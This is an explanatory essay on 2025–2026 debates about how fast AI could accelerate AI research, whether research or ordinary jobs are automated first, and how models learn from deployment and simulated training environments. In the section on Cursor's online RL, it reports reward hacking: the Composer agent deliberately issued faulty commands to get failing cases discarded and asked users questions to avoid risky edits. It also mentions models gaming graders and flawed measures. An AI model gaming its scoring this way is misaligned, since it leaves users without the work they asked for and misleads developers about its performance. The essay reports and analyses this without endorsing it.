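Tamay Besiroglu, who had worked with Erdil on explosive growth and the estimates of r, extended the point when the two spoke to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025. He said that traditional software had improved by about 30 per cent a year, roughly in line with Moore's Law. AI software did the same until laboratories began scaling up their computing in the deep learning era, and then both accelerated together. He added that most new algorithms come from laboratories with many chips rather than universities with few, and that many of the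 important ones, including the transformer (the design behind today's language models), were ways to make better use of hardware.

Patel doubted that the match was causal, pointing out that OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind with much less computing power. Erdil answered that this is compatible with complementary inputs, since either one can be the bottleneck. Even a brilliant laboratory will eventually run out of chips, though having plenty of them won't help a laboratory that is run badly enough to waste them.

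The matching growth rates are decent evidence that compute is an important input but, as Erdil and Barnett acknowledge, almost no evidence about σ. When compute, researchers and efficiency all grow together, a σ of 0.5 and a σ of 1 can produce the same data. The two values lead to different results only when one input grows and the other doesn't, which is the case in dispute. Funding could also explain part of the match, because the investors who paid for more chips after 2012 also paid for more researchers.

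Patel also mentioned a survey by Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, who asked AI researchers how much progress they would make with one-thirtieth of their computing power. They said about a third as much as usual. An AI that thinks 30 times as fast as a person, on the same computers, would also have a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of thought. If it made a third of the normal progress per hour of thought, it would make ten times the normal progress per day. The standard formula with a σ of 0.7 gives only about three times the normal rate.

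Erdil found such answers unconvincing because a researcher who imagines having fewer chips still benefits from the discoveries of better-equipped colleagues and rivals, and nobody has seen what happens when a whole industry has 30 times less computing power. Besiroglu noted that some laboratories give their teams different amounts of computing power and staff. He wanted to see the results, but no laboratory had published them. Even those results might not help much, because companies avoid very lopsided combinations of staff and chips as wasteful.

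### How far apart the forecasts are

The two sides' probabilities in 2025 were not very different. Erdil and Barnett thought a software-only intelligence explosion unlikely but could not rule out that σ was 1 or more. Davidson defined such an explosion as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year without new hardware, and put the chance at 10 to 40 per cent. An increase of that size would take four or five years at the growth rates Erdil and Barnett give for compute and software combined. Davidson said it was hard to tell whether the two sides really disagreed about the conclusion.

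In a later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden modelled the period after AI has fully automated AI research, again with experimental compute held constant. They guessed about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten would. A 20 per cent chance of progress that fast would matter a great deal for safety, even to someone who thought the deployment-first view more likely.

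Dropping the assumption of a fixed stock of computers strengthens both sides' arguments. In the standard formula the ceiling rises in proportion to compute, so if a laboratory's experimental compute grew fourfold in a year, the fivefold ceiling at a σ of 0.7 would become twentyfold. AI researchers could then speed up progress a good deal without a software-only explosion. But each further rise in the ceiling would depend on another delivery of chips, and therefore on the customers and investors who pay for them. Economists began modelling the two loops together in 2026, and the first detailed measurements of how much AI was speeding up research inside a laboratory came that autumn.

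## 2025 and 2026: whether research was automated before ordinary work

The software feedback loop needs AI systems that can do a large part of AI research. If AI learns to do most other jobs first, people will see it change the economy before any such loop begins. If it learns to do AI research first, it could improve very quickly while most offices look much as they do now.

In March 2025 Erdil and Barnett predicted that AI would take over a large share of jobs, across many industries, before it could fully take over R&D. They thought science and technology would speed up a great deal only after that.

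### Fourteen tasks of a medical scientist

The best models of early 2025 were strongest at abstract reasoning, which Erdil and Barnett defined as work that needs only language, logic or mathematics, such as writing reports, coding or proving theorems. If research consisted mainly of such work, AI might well automate it early. To check whether it did, they judged whether abstract reasoning alone would be enough for each of the 14 tasks that O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, lists for medical scientists.

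They answered yes for six, including writing journal articles, applying for grants and standardising drug dosages. The other eight included handling toxic materials safely, preparing tissue samples and using electron microscopes. Only one of the five most important tasks was a yes. (The database scores each task's importance. Weighting the tasks by these scores lowers the share of abstract reasoning only from 43 to 40 per cent.)

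Erdil and Barnett then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations by whether they need only abstract reasoning, skilled use of a computer, or physical presence. Much of the work needed more than abstract reasoning. They concluded that an AI able to take over research would have to operate ordinary software, coordinate with colleagues, keep long projects on track and handle laboratory equipment. They argued that by the time AI could do all of this well, it would already have taken over many routine jobs that need only some of these skills.

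The exercise is good evidence that scientists do much more than think. It is weaker evidence about the order of automation, because Erdil and Barnett didn't apply the same test to ordinary jobs. Their examples of ordinary jobs were retail workers, estate agents and IT professionals. The first two also require physical work, since shop assistants have to stack shelves and estate agents have to show people around houses.

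Medical scientists are also an awkward choice for testing the research-first view, which depends mostly on AI research, because AI researchers work almost entirely on computers. The task descriptions are also too broad to classify reliably. "Plan and direct studies" of disease got a no, although much of the planning could happen at a desk, while teaching laboratory procedures got a yes, although someone has to show students how to use the equipment. GPT-4.5 had to work from the same kind of description.

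The prediction also uses unequal thresholds, since it compares when AI takes over the last research task with when it takes over a large share of ordinary jobs. The last task in almost any occupation will probably be automated late, so the prediction could come true even if AI had transformed research years earlier.

### Reasons to expect research first

Davidson had already given several reasons to expect AI to automate AI research early, and critics of the 2025 essay added more. One was that researchers are highly paid, while the first AI systems able to do a whole job may be expensive to run. A system that costs $100 an hour is worth using in place of a researcher who costs $300, but not in place of a clerk who costs $25.

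Ability also matters more in research than in most work, because a much better scientist may find something that nobody else would have found, while a slightly better payroll clerk makes slightly fewer mistakes. If AI becomes superhuman at reasoning before it becomes competent at everything else, that uneven ability would be most valuable in research.

An AI that usually fails can also be useful in much of research, where wrong answers are easy to detect and discard. If it has a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 99 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Surgery, by contrast, requires many correct steps in a row, and an AI that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. Research loses this advantage when wrong answers are expensive to detect, as in a drug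 trial.

The critics also repeated two of Davidson's reasons, light regulation and the laboratories' knowledge of their own work. They added that AI companies can train models on years of their own code and experiments.

Daniel Paleka made a stronger claim about the companies' motives in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025). He argued that every laboratory serious about winning is trying to automate AI research, and works on other abilities only to attract investment or earn money. AI would therefore take over the research gradually, under constant pressure from the laboratories, and then reach teachers and novelists more abruptly.

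"Only to earn money" is a large exception, since Erdil and Barnett expected AI companies to find ordinary work more profitable. But either motive would lead a company to automate software engineering. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) that the United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs with median pay of around $70,000. That is roughly $230 billion a year in pay for the engineers and $25 billion for the writers. A company following Erdil and Barnett's advice to automate whatever earns the most would therefore put coding well ahead of writing, and coding is a large part of AI research.

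Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index, a study of how people use its Claude models, found that use was concentrated in a small number of tasks, most of them related to coding. Coding is an ordinary job, but commercial demand for automating it was also helping to automate research.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics changed faster than any other research field. Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve a school competition problem in 2024. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

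A more famous problem was solved on 8 September. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that it can, by showing that a smooth force acting on a fluid at rest can produce a singularity, a point where the equations stop giving finite answers. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that a computer checked the proof in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics.

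The run shows why it matters that research can tolerate failure. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI had its model try all six unsolved prize problems and didn't expect it to solve any. The effort grew from about 100 AI agents to as many as 10,000, which worked for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. The Navier–Stokes work cost millions of dollars in computing. Solving one of the six was a historic success in mathematics, but the same success rate would be unacceptable in ordinary work such as payroll.

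It is less clear how independently the AI worked. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, partly using OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI said neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before it became public, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. This matters more for who deserves credit for the ideas than for what AI can now do. The September proof was not an isolated case, as OpenAI released hundreds of other AI-generated results in October.

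These systems have not yet done the kind of work that many mathematicians do. People chose the problems, including the Millennium Prize problem, which the Clay Mathematics Institute had stated precisely in 2000. Patel quotes Toby Ord as saying there is "very little evidence" so far that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics, and replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. Both points are right, since Ord is addressing whether AI can do the whole of a mathematician's job, while Patel is addressing how much it can achieve by doing part of one.

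The result partly supports and partly contradicts Erdil and Barnett's prediction. They had said that abstract reasoning would be the easiest part of research for AI, and mathematics involves more of it than any other field. But they also expected no large acceleration in science until AI had mastered the messier demands of ordinary work, and in mathematics the acceleration came first.

### AI research, task by task

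The automation of AI research is harder to track because the field has no equivalent of a list of open problems. The occupational database lists 15 tasks for "Computer and Information Research Scientists", but the first, analysing problems and developing solutions "involving computer hardware and software", could describe almost anything an AI engineer does.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list. Drawing on a literature review and brainstorming, it divides the work of a leading AI company into six categories and over sixty tasks. One category is operations, which includes watching training runs for signs of trouble, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping finished models available to customers. The paper splits a task when its parts seem likely to be automated at very different times, and it rates how far current AI automates each task.

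| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Occasional help, such as looking something up, that doesn't change how people work |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
| 4 | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves |
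| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

The ratings are admittedly subjective, and adding them up would not show how close AI is to automating research. Nobody knows which tasks AI has to take over before progress accelerates sharply. Some tasks may become unnecessary (AI systems might not need to write each other memos, for example), and future AI might make progress in ways that don't resemble today's research. The list is still clearly better than the labels from March 2025, because it distinguishes levels of help that a yes or no would hide.

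In September 2026, Anthropic applied the scale to its own work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Reuters, 2026) reports that in August Claude "led" (level 4) 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from about 1 per cent in March. Claude collaborated on more than 90 per cent and was fully autonomous in none of it. Anthropic was rating its own product, and it can be hard to decide which of two levels a task belongs to. But generous ratings alone can't explain so large a change in five months, unless the standard also changed.

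### Office work and laboratory work

AI performance on tests of office work varied widely depending on how well defined the tasks were. OpenAI's GDPval uses well-defined professional tasks that take an expert about seven hours on average. By early 2026, GPT-5.2 had matched the experts on this test. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses complete freelance projects, the same model succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time.

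The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the index contains 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, worth $600 each on average, and that human judges decide whether the AI's version is at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score rose from 2.5 per cent when the index was released to 15.8 per cent, achieved by Anthropic's Fable 5, less than eight months later.

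Later models do better on long tasks that a computer can mark. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 professional tasks from 55 branches of industry, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a pass rate of 45.9 per cent. Its average score is 77.4 per cent, which suggests that it often gets most of a task right without completing it. Partly completed work is useful to a supervisor who can finish it, but much less useful to a client who wanted to avoid hiring anyone.

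Even high scores on such tests would not show that AI can replace the people who do the work. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test, and concluded that the tasks in all three were too self-contained. Office work also includes finding out what the client wants, noticing that last month's figures were wrong, and asking the right colleague.

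Anthropic's 26 per cent and the 15.8 per cent for freelance projects measure different things, so they do not show that research is ahead. Anthropic's figure counts work that AI mostly completes under supervision. A successful freelance project is closer to level 5 on Epoch's scale, because the AI has to deliver a finished product, and Anthropic reported no research automated to that level. A fair comparison would require rating accountants' and lawyers' tasks on the same scale, in firms that use AI as heavily as an AI laboratory does.

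Ho's small experiment from February 2026 is a fairer comparison, because its three tasks came from one job. Ho asked AI agents to rebuild the interactive website for Epoch's GATE model, to write an article from supplied data, and to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. The rebuilt website worked but gave wrong results. The article still had so many small errors after two rounds of comments that Ho preferred to start again. The copying, which takes Ho about two hours of tedious clicking, went worst. One agent could not select all the text, and another invented the footnotes.

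The agents are out of date, and newer ones would certainly do better, but it is still interesting that the clerical task was the hardest. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had found something similar. Measured by how long they take a person, the tasks that AI could complete by looking at a screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter than those it could complete in METR's main tests. This supports Erdil and Barnett's claim that such skills hold back the automation of researchers. But office jobs involve a lot of the same clicking and copying, so it also weakens their claim that AI would take over ordinary jobs first.

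Laboratory science is also harder to automate because someone or something has to handle the samples. Automating that work, like automating nursing and shop work, depends on capable robots. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a debate with Kokotajlo in which Erdil predicted that by some time in 2027 AI would be able to control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Growing cells or dissecting a mouse takes more dexterity than folding a shirt, and mistakes matter more. AI is therefore taking over the analysis and writing in biology and chemistry well before the experiments, which is closer to the order Erdil and Barnett expected than what happened in mathematics.

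By December 2026, AI had not fully taken over either research or a large share of ordinary jobs, so the strict form of the prediction was still unresolved. The distinction between research and ordinary work was a poor guide to what AI would do first. AI took on computer work with a clear test of success, such as proofs and commercial software, before it took on manual work or work that only a client can judge.

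### Whether AI research can be checked like a proof

If clear tests of success matter so much, the order in which research and ordinary work are automated depends partly on whether AI research has such tests. Patel argues that it does, which is a large part of why his forecast in November 2026 was much shorter.

According to Patel, solving well-defined problems is worth more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a new theory usually matters more to them than one more settled conjecture. AI companies mainly want a method that makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and they can use it without knowing why it works. An AI that tried thousands of combinations of known ideas could therefore make a lot of progress without any deep new theory.

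Patel's example is the transformer, published in 2017. Its central component, a way for a model to pick out the relevant parts of a text, already existed. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks somebody could have combined the pieces two years earlier. If so, a tireless searcher with a good test might have done it.

Cindy Wu objected that it is easy to tell a system to raise a score but much harder to find a score that rises only when the model improves. AI trained on a flawed measure tends to learn to exploit the flaw. Wu thinks that turning vague goals into measures that AI cannot game is most of the work of building general AI, and that Patel had taken it for granted.

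Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that good measures already exist. During the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and researchers can measure how well it predicts text it has never seen. They could also measure how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or test whether one trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Patel adds that methods that succeed on a narrow test often work generally. For example, researchers built the transformer to improve translation, and they developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems.

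The second answer concerns data. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the improvement than better designs did. Most of the gains in data came from filtering text more carefully and generating artificial text. Machine learning researchers can do both without being experts in law or medicine, so an automated researcher might do them too.

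These answers work best for the first stage of training, which is the stage the public datasets in the comparison are for. Wu's problem is most serious later, when a company wants a model to write a sound legal brief or manage a project and has no simple way to score the result. The examples of narrow tests that led to general methods are also the ones people remember, and many other ideas raised a score but proved useless elsewhere.

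Testing an idea also takes far more resources in AI research than in mathematics. The Lean verification of the Navier–Stokes proof took 17 hours, and a proof that passes stays correct. A laboratory can test a new training method only by training models, so even with perfect measures, automated researchers would compete for the compute to run experiments. Patel's comparison is therefore a good argument that AI can soon learn to do much of AI researchers' work, but it does not show how much faster the field would then move.

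Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, accepts much of this but does not expect models to become "dramatically different in nature". Lambert expects AI to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to train models on thousands of chips. Experiments would then be much easier to run, but good ideas about what to try would be scarce. Lambert and Patel disagree about whether patient searching can replace good ideas. The Navier–Stokes result is some evidence that it can when the question is already clear.

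### Tasks, jobs and whole fields

Much of the confusion about the order of automation comes from not distinguishing between AI taking over a task, taking over someone's whole job, and making an entire field advance faster. None of these guarantees the next, and AI can speed up a field without taking over anyone's whole job.

Jobs survive the loss of some tasks because people move to the tasks that remain. Ho gives the example of Epoch's podcast. If AI became better than the staff at preparing questions, the staff would concentrate on following up on answers during the conversation, which also takes skill. Ho expected AI to be able to do all three tasks in the February experiment by about early 2029, but did not expect to be out of work by then.

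*AI's most important number has never been measured*, a 2026 forum post, applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to how much AI can speed up a field. If people still have to do a fixed fraction of the work at their old speed, that fraction limits the overall gain, however fast AI does the rest.

| Share of the work people still do | AI does the rest 10 times faster | AI does the rest instantly |
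|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

The post mainly objects that nobody has measured the fraction of the work that people would still have to do. Published estimates are based on the time people spend on tasks now, which may be far more than the work requires. A scientist who spends a day a week in meetings might need only an hour of them if AI did the rest of the project. The fraction can also rise, because somebody has to check what the AI produces. The rule also applies only if researchers go on working in the same way. If they can switch to methods that use more of what AI does easily, such as simulating a thousand molecules before making one, the limit is higher than the one in the table.

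Still, the table shows that a field can speed up several times over while people keep a tenth or a fifth of the work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticises Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking this possibility. METR argues that AI research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automates it, so waiting for full automation as the warning sign could mean noticing too late. Similarly, even if Erdil and Barnett are right that a large share of ordinary jobs will be automated before the last AI researcher's job is, AI research could be moving much faster long before either happens.

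## 2025 and 2026: how much AI systems gain from being used in real work

A laboratory that automates its own research still has to teach its models every other job people do. Some supporters of the deployment-first view doubt it can do this inside a data centre, because people learn most of what they know about a job by doing it. For example, a payroll clerk knows which manager always sends the overtime figures late, though nobody has written it down. If AI systems can learn such things only on the job, firms will have to deploy AI widely before it can become broadly capable, however fast AI research goes.

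Hanson's point about small insights from many users was an early version of this argument. Erdil gave a newer version in the 2025 conversation with Patel, saying that many human skills have no good training data and that jobs involve much more than the tasks people associate with them. Travel agents, for instance, spend most of their time on things other than booking flights. Erdil also mentioned an attempt to have Claude play the video game *Pokémon Red*. Claude got stuck in a cave for 48 hours, though it could probably have told a player how to get through it.

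The example shows that a model needs practice as well as reading, but not that the practice has to happen in the real world, since developers can run as many copies of *Pokémon Red* as they like in a data centre.

Real work can improve AI in at least three ways:

- Records of use: a company records what customers do with its product's output, and trains the next version on those records.
- Practice environments: people who know a job build a simulation of it, and a model practises there before release.
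- Learning on the job: a released model retains what it learns in a workplace and gets better at working there.

Practice environments don't require anyone to deploy AI, because the people who build them can draw on their own experience of the job.

### Retraining a product on its users' responses

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has published an unusually clear account of learning from records of use. Its Tab model guesses a programmer's next edit, and the programmer can accept the guess by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how they improved it with reinforcement learning (RL), a method that scores a model's actions and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. It works in a loop:

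1. The model looks at the code and either suggests an edit or shows nothing.
2. The programmer's response becomes a score. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0.
3. Training adjusts the model to raise its average score.
4. Cursor releases the adjusted model to its users and collects new responses. Each round takes an hour and a half to two hours.

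If the chance that a programmer accepts a suggestion is p, the average score for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which simplifies to p − 0.25. The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. (The real scoring rule also allows for the length of the suggestion and for further edits elsewhere in the code.)

Repeated releases are essential because the method requires responses to the current model's suggestions. Once training changes the model, the responses already collected are to an earlier version's suggestions, so a large archive of past use would not be enough.

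The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the old one, and the share that programmers accepted was 28 per cent higher, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, then in the same situations they would accept about 30 of the new model's 79 and reject 49 instead of 70. Almost all of the gain came from interrupting programmers less. Knowing when not to make a suggestion is useful and would be hard to learn without users, but it doesn't help a model do a different job.

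A coding tool can also easily raise its acceptance rate by suggesting only obvious code. GitHub's *The road to better completions* therefore reports a second measure alongside the acceptance rate for a new version of Copilot, its rival product. The acceptance rate rose by 12 per cent, and the amount of suggested text that programmers accepted and kept rose by 20 per cent.

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, an AI agent for longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they could release an improved version as often as every five hours. In a comparison between versions, the agent's edits were 2.3 per cent more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.1 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are modest for a process that uses billions of words and word fragments in every round.

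The agent also learned to exploit the scoring. At first Cursor discarded cases in which the agent issued a faulty command, so the agent learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task. Later it started asking users questions to avoid risky edits, because it lost no points for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch in live use than in a simulation, since real users notice when their work isn't getting done. This is true of problems that users complain about within the hour, but a user may not discover for months that an accepted edit was bad.

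Longer tasks slow this kind of learning. A million customers who each judged one finished project a week would provide about 143,000 judgements a day, a tiny fraction of the requests that Tab handles. Each judgement would be a better measure of the work's quality, but it would be harder to tell which of a thousand steps caused a failure.

AI can sometimes replace users as a source of training feedback. To train the Copilot model that suggests a programmer's next edit, GitHub had a large reasoning model grade its output, which let it learn from unlabelled code. Cursor also relies heavily on simulation, even though it can learn quickly from its customers. When it released Composer 2.5 in May 2026, it attributed the improvement to more training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods.

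### Limits on using customers' data

AI companies can't train on everything their customers do. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both told business customers that their data would not be used for training by default. The records most useful for training a model in a profession are often the most sensitive. For example, a law firm's drafts with a partner's corrections contain information the firm has a duty to its clients to keep confidential.

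Competition between firms also limits how much AI systems can learn from real work. The firm with the best method of chasing late invoices has little reason to let an AI bookkeeper pass it on to rivals. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. If what a model learned at one firm stayed there, customers would be more willing to share their data, but wide use would no longer improve the general model.

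Removing names from customer data doesn't fully solve the problem, because a method can be valuable without a name attached. In the Navier–Stokes case, OpenAI could not rule out having benefited from anonymised customer data. If a company can't tell what its model has learned from a particular customer, it will find it hard to promise that customer much.

These limits matter most in law, medicine and finance, where the deployment-first argument depends most on the data. They probably matter least for consumer products and coding tools, which are heavily used and get quick feedback.

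### The market for simulated jobs

A laboratory can avoid many of these restrictions by paying someone to build a copy of the workplace. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers about how this works.

A training environment might imitate Excel or a website for renting holiday homes. The model gets a task there, such as making a table of revenue by region, and an automatic grader scores the result. The model attempts the task many times, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, the model can't learn anything from comparing them. Buyers therefore often want tasks that the model solves at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time.

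Creating the tasks and the grader requires knowledge of the real job, including which requests are typical, which mistakes are serious and what a good result looks like. One supplier told Barber and Denain that this knowledge, along with skill at prompting AI, matters more for creating tasks than machine learning skills do.

The interviews and the reports they cite suggest these prices:

| What a laboratory buys | Typical price |
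|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, and rarely $20,000 |
| A copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Exclusive use of an environment or task | 4 to 5 times the normal price |

In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. At $1,000 a task, $1 billion would buy a million tasks. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, estimates that current training uses about a million environments, and says that reinforcement learning now generally uses more computing than the first stage of training. The laboratory Reflection, for example, used 6,144 chips for just under four weeks to teach its Beam model to predict text, and then about 10,500 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning.

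Environments are still cheap compared with computing. OpenAI alone expected to spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. But spending on environments may be low partly because good ones are scarce. Suppliers told Barber and Denain that maintaining quality was the hardest part of growing, and one laboratory researcher complained that many copied websites were too buggy to be useful. Another problem is that models can game some graders.

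Investors and established data companies have moved into building training environments for AI agents. Surge, a data-labelling company with $1.2 billion in annual revenue, set up a new division to build them, according to Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025). Its competitor Mercor bought Deeptune, a specialist in these environments, in July 2026 (Riley, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, 2026). The same month, Bespoke Labs raised $40 million to build environments (Dina, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, 2026). In October, the start-up Plato raised $16 million for simulated jobs, and its backers include Microsoft's head of AI (Stanciuc, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, 2026).

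Mathematics and coding dominated this market at first, but by the time Barber and Denain did their interviews, office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records had become one of its main areas of growth. One supplier said that laboratories look for work that is both valuable and easy to measure. The laboratories are therefore trying to teach models ordinary work before release, rather than waiting to learn from customers' use.

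### Why Mechanize builds them

Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, the leading advocates of the deployment-first view, founded the best-known supplier, Mechanize, in 2025. Its long-term aim is to automate all valuable work. *Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025) argues that experts' unwritten knowledge has become the bottleneck in AI progress.

Besiroglu and colleagues give the example of an infrastructure engineer, who keeps a company's computer systems running. A model that learns from simple tests can write code that works in the test. But the engineer has to build systems that keep working when a machine fails, traffic triples or somebody attacks them, and a model can learn to do this only in an environment that includes all of these events. They therefore want specialists to spend months building each environment, instead of having low-paid contractors label examples.

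They also compare two AI systems, AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3. AlphaGo Zero used more computing in training but could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays, translate and program. They say the main difference was what each had trained on. This is a fair argument that the choice of training material matters. But GPT-3 learned from text that people had already put online, so its success doesn't show that a model has to do real work.

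*The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) estimates how much practice models will need. DeepSeek's R1 model trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person roughly six years of non-stop work at five minutes each. To use as much computing for practice as leading laboratories then used for learning from text, a model would need tasks that would take a person about 10,000 years. At eight hours each, that would be about 11 million tasks, costing between $2 billion and $22 billion at the usual prices.

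Barnett and colleagues suggest having models rebuild existing software from a detailed description, so that fewer tasks have to be written by hand. The grader then only has to check whether the copy behaves like the original. They acknowledge that this is an artificial kind of programming and doubt that it would be enough to automate all labour, since it wouldn't teach models management or planning outside software.

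Mechanize's own test is similar. A model has 24 hours to write a program that imitates the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console. 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, describes the test and reports that Mechanize raised $9.1 million in April 2026 at a valuation of $500 million. Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026) reports that by August, Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. That would be over $40 million for each of Mechanize's roughly 35 staff. Under the proposed terms, Google would hire some of the staff and license the technology, and Mechanize would continue as a separate company. IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) reports that Google completed the deal in September, and that Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind in August.

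Google wanted better AI for coding, so Mechanize's business has so far helped to automate AI research as well as ordinary work. Mechanize is therefore weak evidence that automating research and automating ordinary work require separate efforts.

Its method also weakens the strongest form of the claim about data centres. If experts can put what they know into a simulation, a model can learn much of it before it has any customers. Besiroglu and colleagues present simulations as a substitute for use in real work "until AIs can learn through real-world trial and error like humans do". They sell such simulations, so they have a financial interest in calling simulations the bottleneck, but the prices laboratories pay suggest that the buyers partly agree.

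### What a simulation leaves out

*This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026) applies the idea of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a machine's performance in simulation and in reality. The robotics company Figure taught a robot to walk in simulation, and it then walked in the real world without further changes. Teaching a robot to use a hammer this way is much harder because a hammer, unlike a floor, moves as the robot uses it, and a small error in the simulated friction can produce a technique that fails with a real hammer.

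According to Lee, exact rules determine whether a program runs or a mathematical proof is correct, but most other office jobs involve people, whose behaviour is far harder to simulate. Lee therefore doubts that AI will massively disrupt other professions in 2027 or 2028.

Cursor's experience supports part of this. Jackson and colleagues wanted real users because they found it much easier to simulate the computer that their agent works on than the person instructing it. But the gains from those users were small, which suggests that simulations of coding work were not missing very much. Simulations of sales or teaching could miss much more, because most of the job there depends on how other people react.

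Such a gap can also shrink. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robots to follow the path of language models, first imitating large amounts of human behaviour and then practising in simulation. Vedder proposes using real-world data to build better simulations. Deployment would still help in that case, but a moderate amount might be enough to build a simulation that any number of robots could use.

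How well skills carry over from one task to another also matters. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, discussed this in Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). If superintelligence had still not transformed the world by 2036, Millidge would first suspect that AI had become extremely good at everything people had put into a test or an environment, but not at the real versions. Millidge thought this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already produces some skills that carry over. But one supplier told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks carry over less well than other kinds.

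### What improved the public training data

If experience of real work were the main source of better training data, people with that experience should have made most of the improvements. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) provides some evidence against this, at least for the first stage of training. Patel and Han took a published model design and a public text dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 (Patel has since described the period as ending in 2026). They trained small models on different combinations, such as a 2019 design with 2025 data, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice.

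Better data cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were mostly independent, so together they would cut it by a factor of about 44. Data accounts for roughly two-thirds of that reduction on a logarithmic scale.

The changes in the data were mainly technical. The 2019 collection contained web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and approved of. Later collections drew on the whole web, and researchers trained programs to pick out the pages most likely to improve a model. As Patel argued, none of this required experience in other professions.

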